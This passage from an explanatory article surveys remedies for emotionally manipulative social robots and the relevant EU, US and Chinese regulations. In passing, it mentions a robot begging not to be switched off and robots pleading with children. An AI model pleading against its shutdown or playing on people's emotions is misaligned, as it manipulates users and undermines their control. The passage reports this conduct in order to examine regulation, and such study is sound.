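Scheutz has suggested making robots continually remind users that they are machines without emotions, or else giving robots emotions or moral rules of their own. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt both remedies. Reminders might not prevent attachment and could spoil the comfort of a robot pet, and the ethical rules programmed so far work only in narrow settings. They would rather make manufacturers prove that a robot benefits children or vulnerable older people before selling it for their use, much as drug companies must.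 That would be hard, because few studies last long enough. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), which advises France's national research centre, has called for large, long-term studies of how social robots affect users' attachment, emotional state and freedom to decide.

### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

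Randomised experiments, such as the one where NAO begged not to be switched off, are well suited to showing that a display changes decisions. But sparing a robot or taking a snack harms nobody, and researchers can't ethically cause serious harm. Evidence of harm would have to come from sales records, complaints or long-term studies. A robot like Reeti, which replays a fixed performance, might not count as an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer its outputs from its inputs.

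A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It doesn't require a deceptive technique, so it better fits a robot that pleads with a child, but it has the same threshold of significant harm. EU consumer law may apply when smaller sums are involved, because it prohibits adverts that directly urge children to buy something or to pester their parents for it.

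The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition concern what a system detects, so they don't restrict what a robot's face displays. Since February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A commercial version of iCat, the chess robot that estimated schoolchildren's feelings partly from their faces, would probably break this rule, but a robot that simply looked sad whenever a child lost would not. In other settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the resulting duties until as late as December 2027.

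Disclosure rules that took effect in August 2026 require providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it. A plastic robot with a screen for a face is obviously a machine, so the first requirement may add nothing. The experiments also suggest that this requirement addresses the wrong problem, since people respond to robots even when they know they are machines.

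American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that hold human-like conversations, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot isn't human. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to give similar reminders to users of all ages.

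Neither law is limited to software on a screen. California's definition would probably cover a talking companion such as Moxie, but not a robot dog that expresses itself only with its ears and tail, even if its owner became very attached to it. The reminders resemble Scheutz's proposal and raise the same doubts. No experiment described here tested them on robot owners, and most sessions were far too short to reach a three-hour reminder.

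China's internet regulator addressed emotional influence more directly in December 2025, when it published draft rules for AI products and services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users through text, images, audio or video. That description is broad enough to include a talking robot. The draft would ban providers from using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions and from offering services that imitate an elderly user's relatives. Providers would also have to intervene when users show signs of dependence and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

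The EU's ban on manipulation requires proof of significant harm, but the prohibition on emotional traps doesn't, so a controlled experiment could supply much of the evidence. Researchers could compare the purchases people make with an expressive robot and a plain one, then ask a week later which purchases they regret. The duty to detect dependence would be harder to enforce, because researchers have no agreed test for it in robot owners, and a robot that monitors its owner for signs of distress has to collect more information about their emotions.
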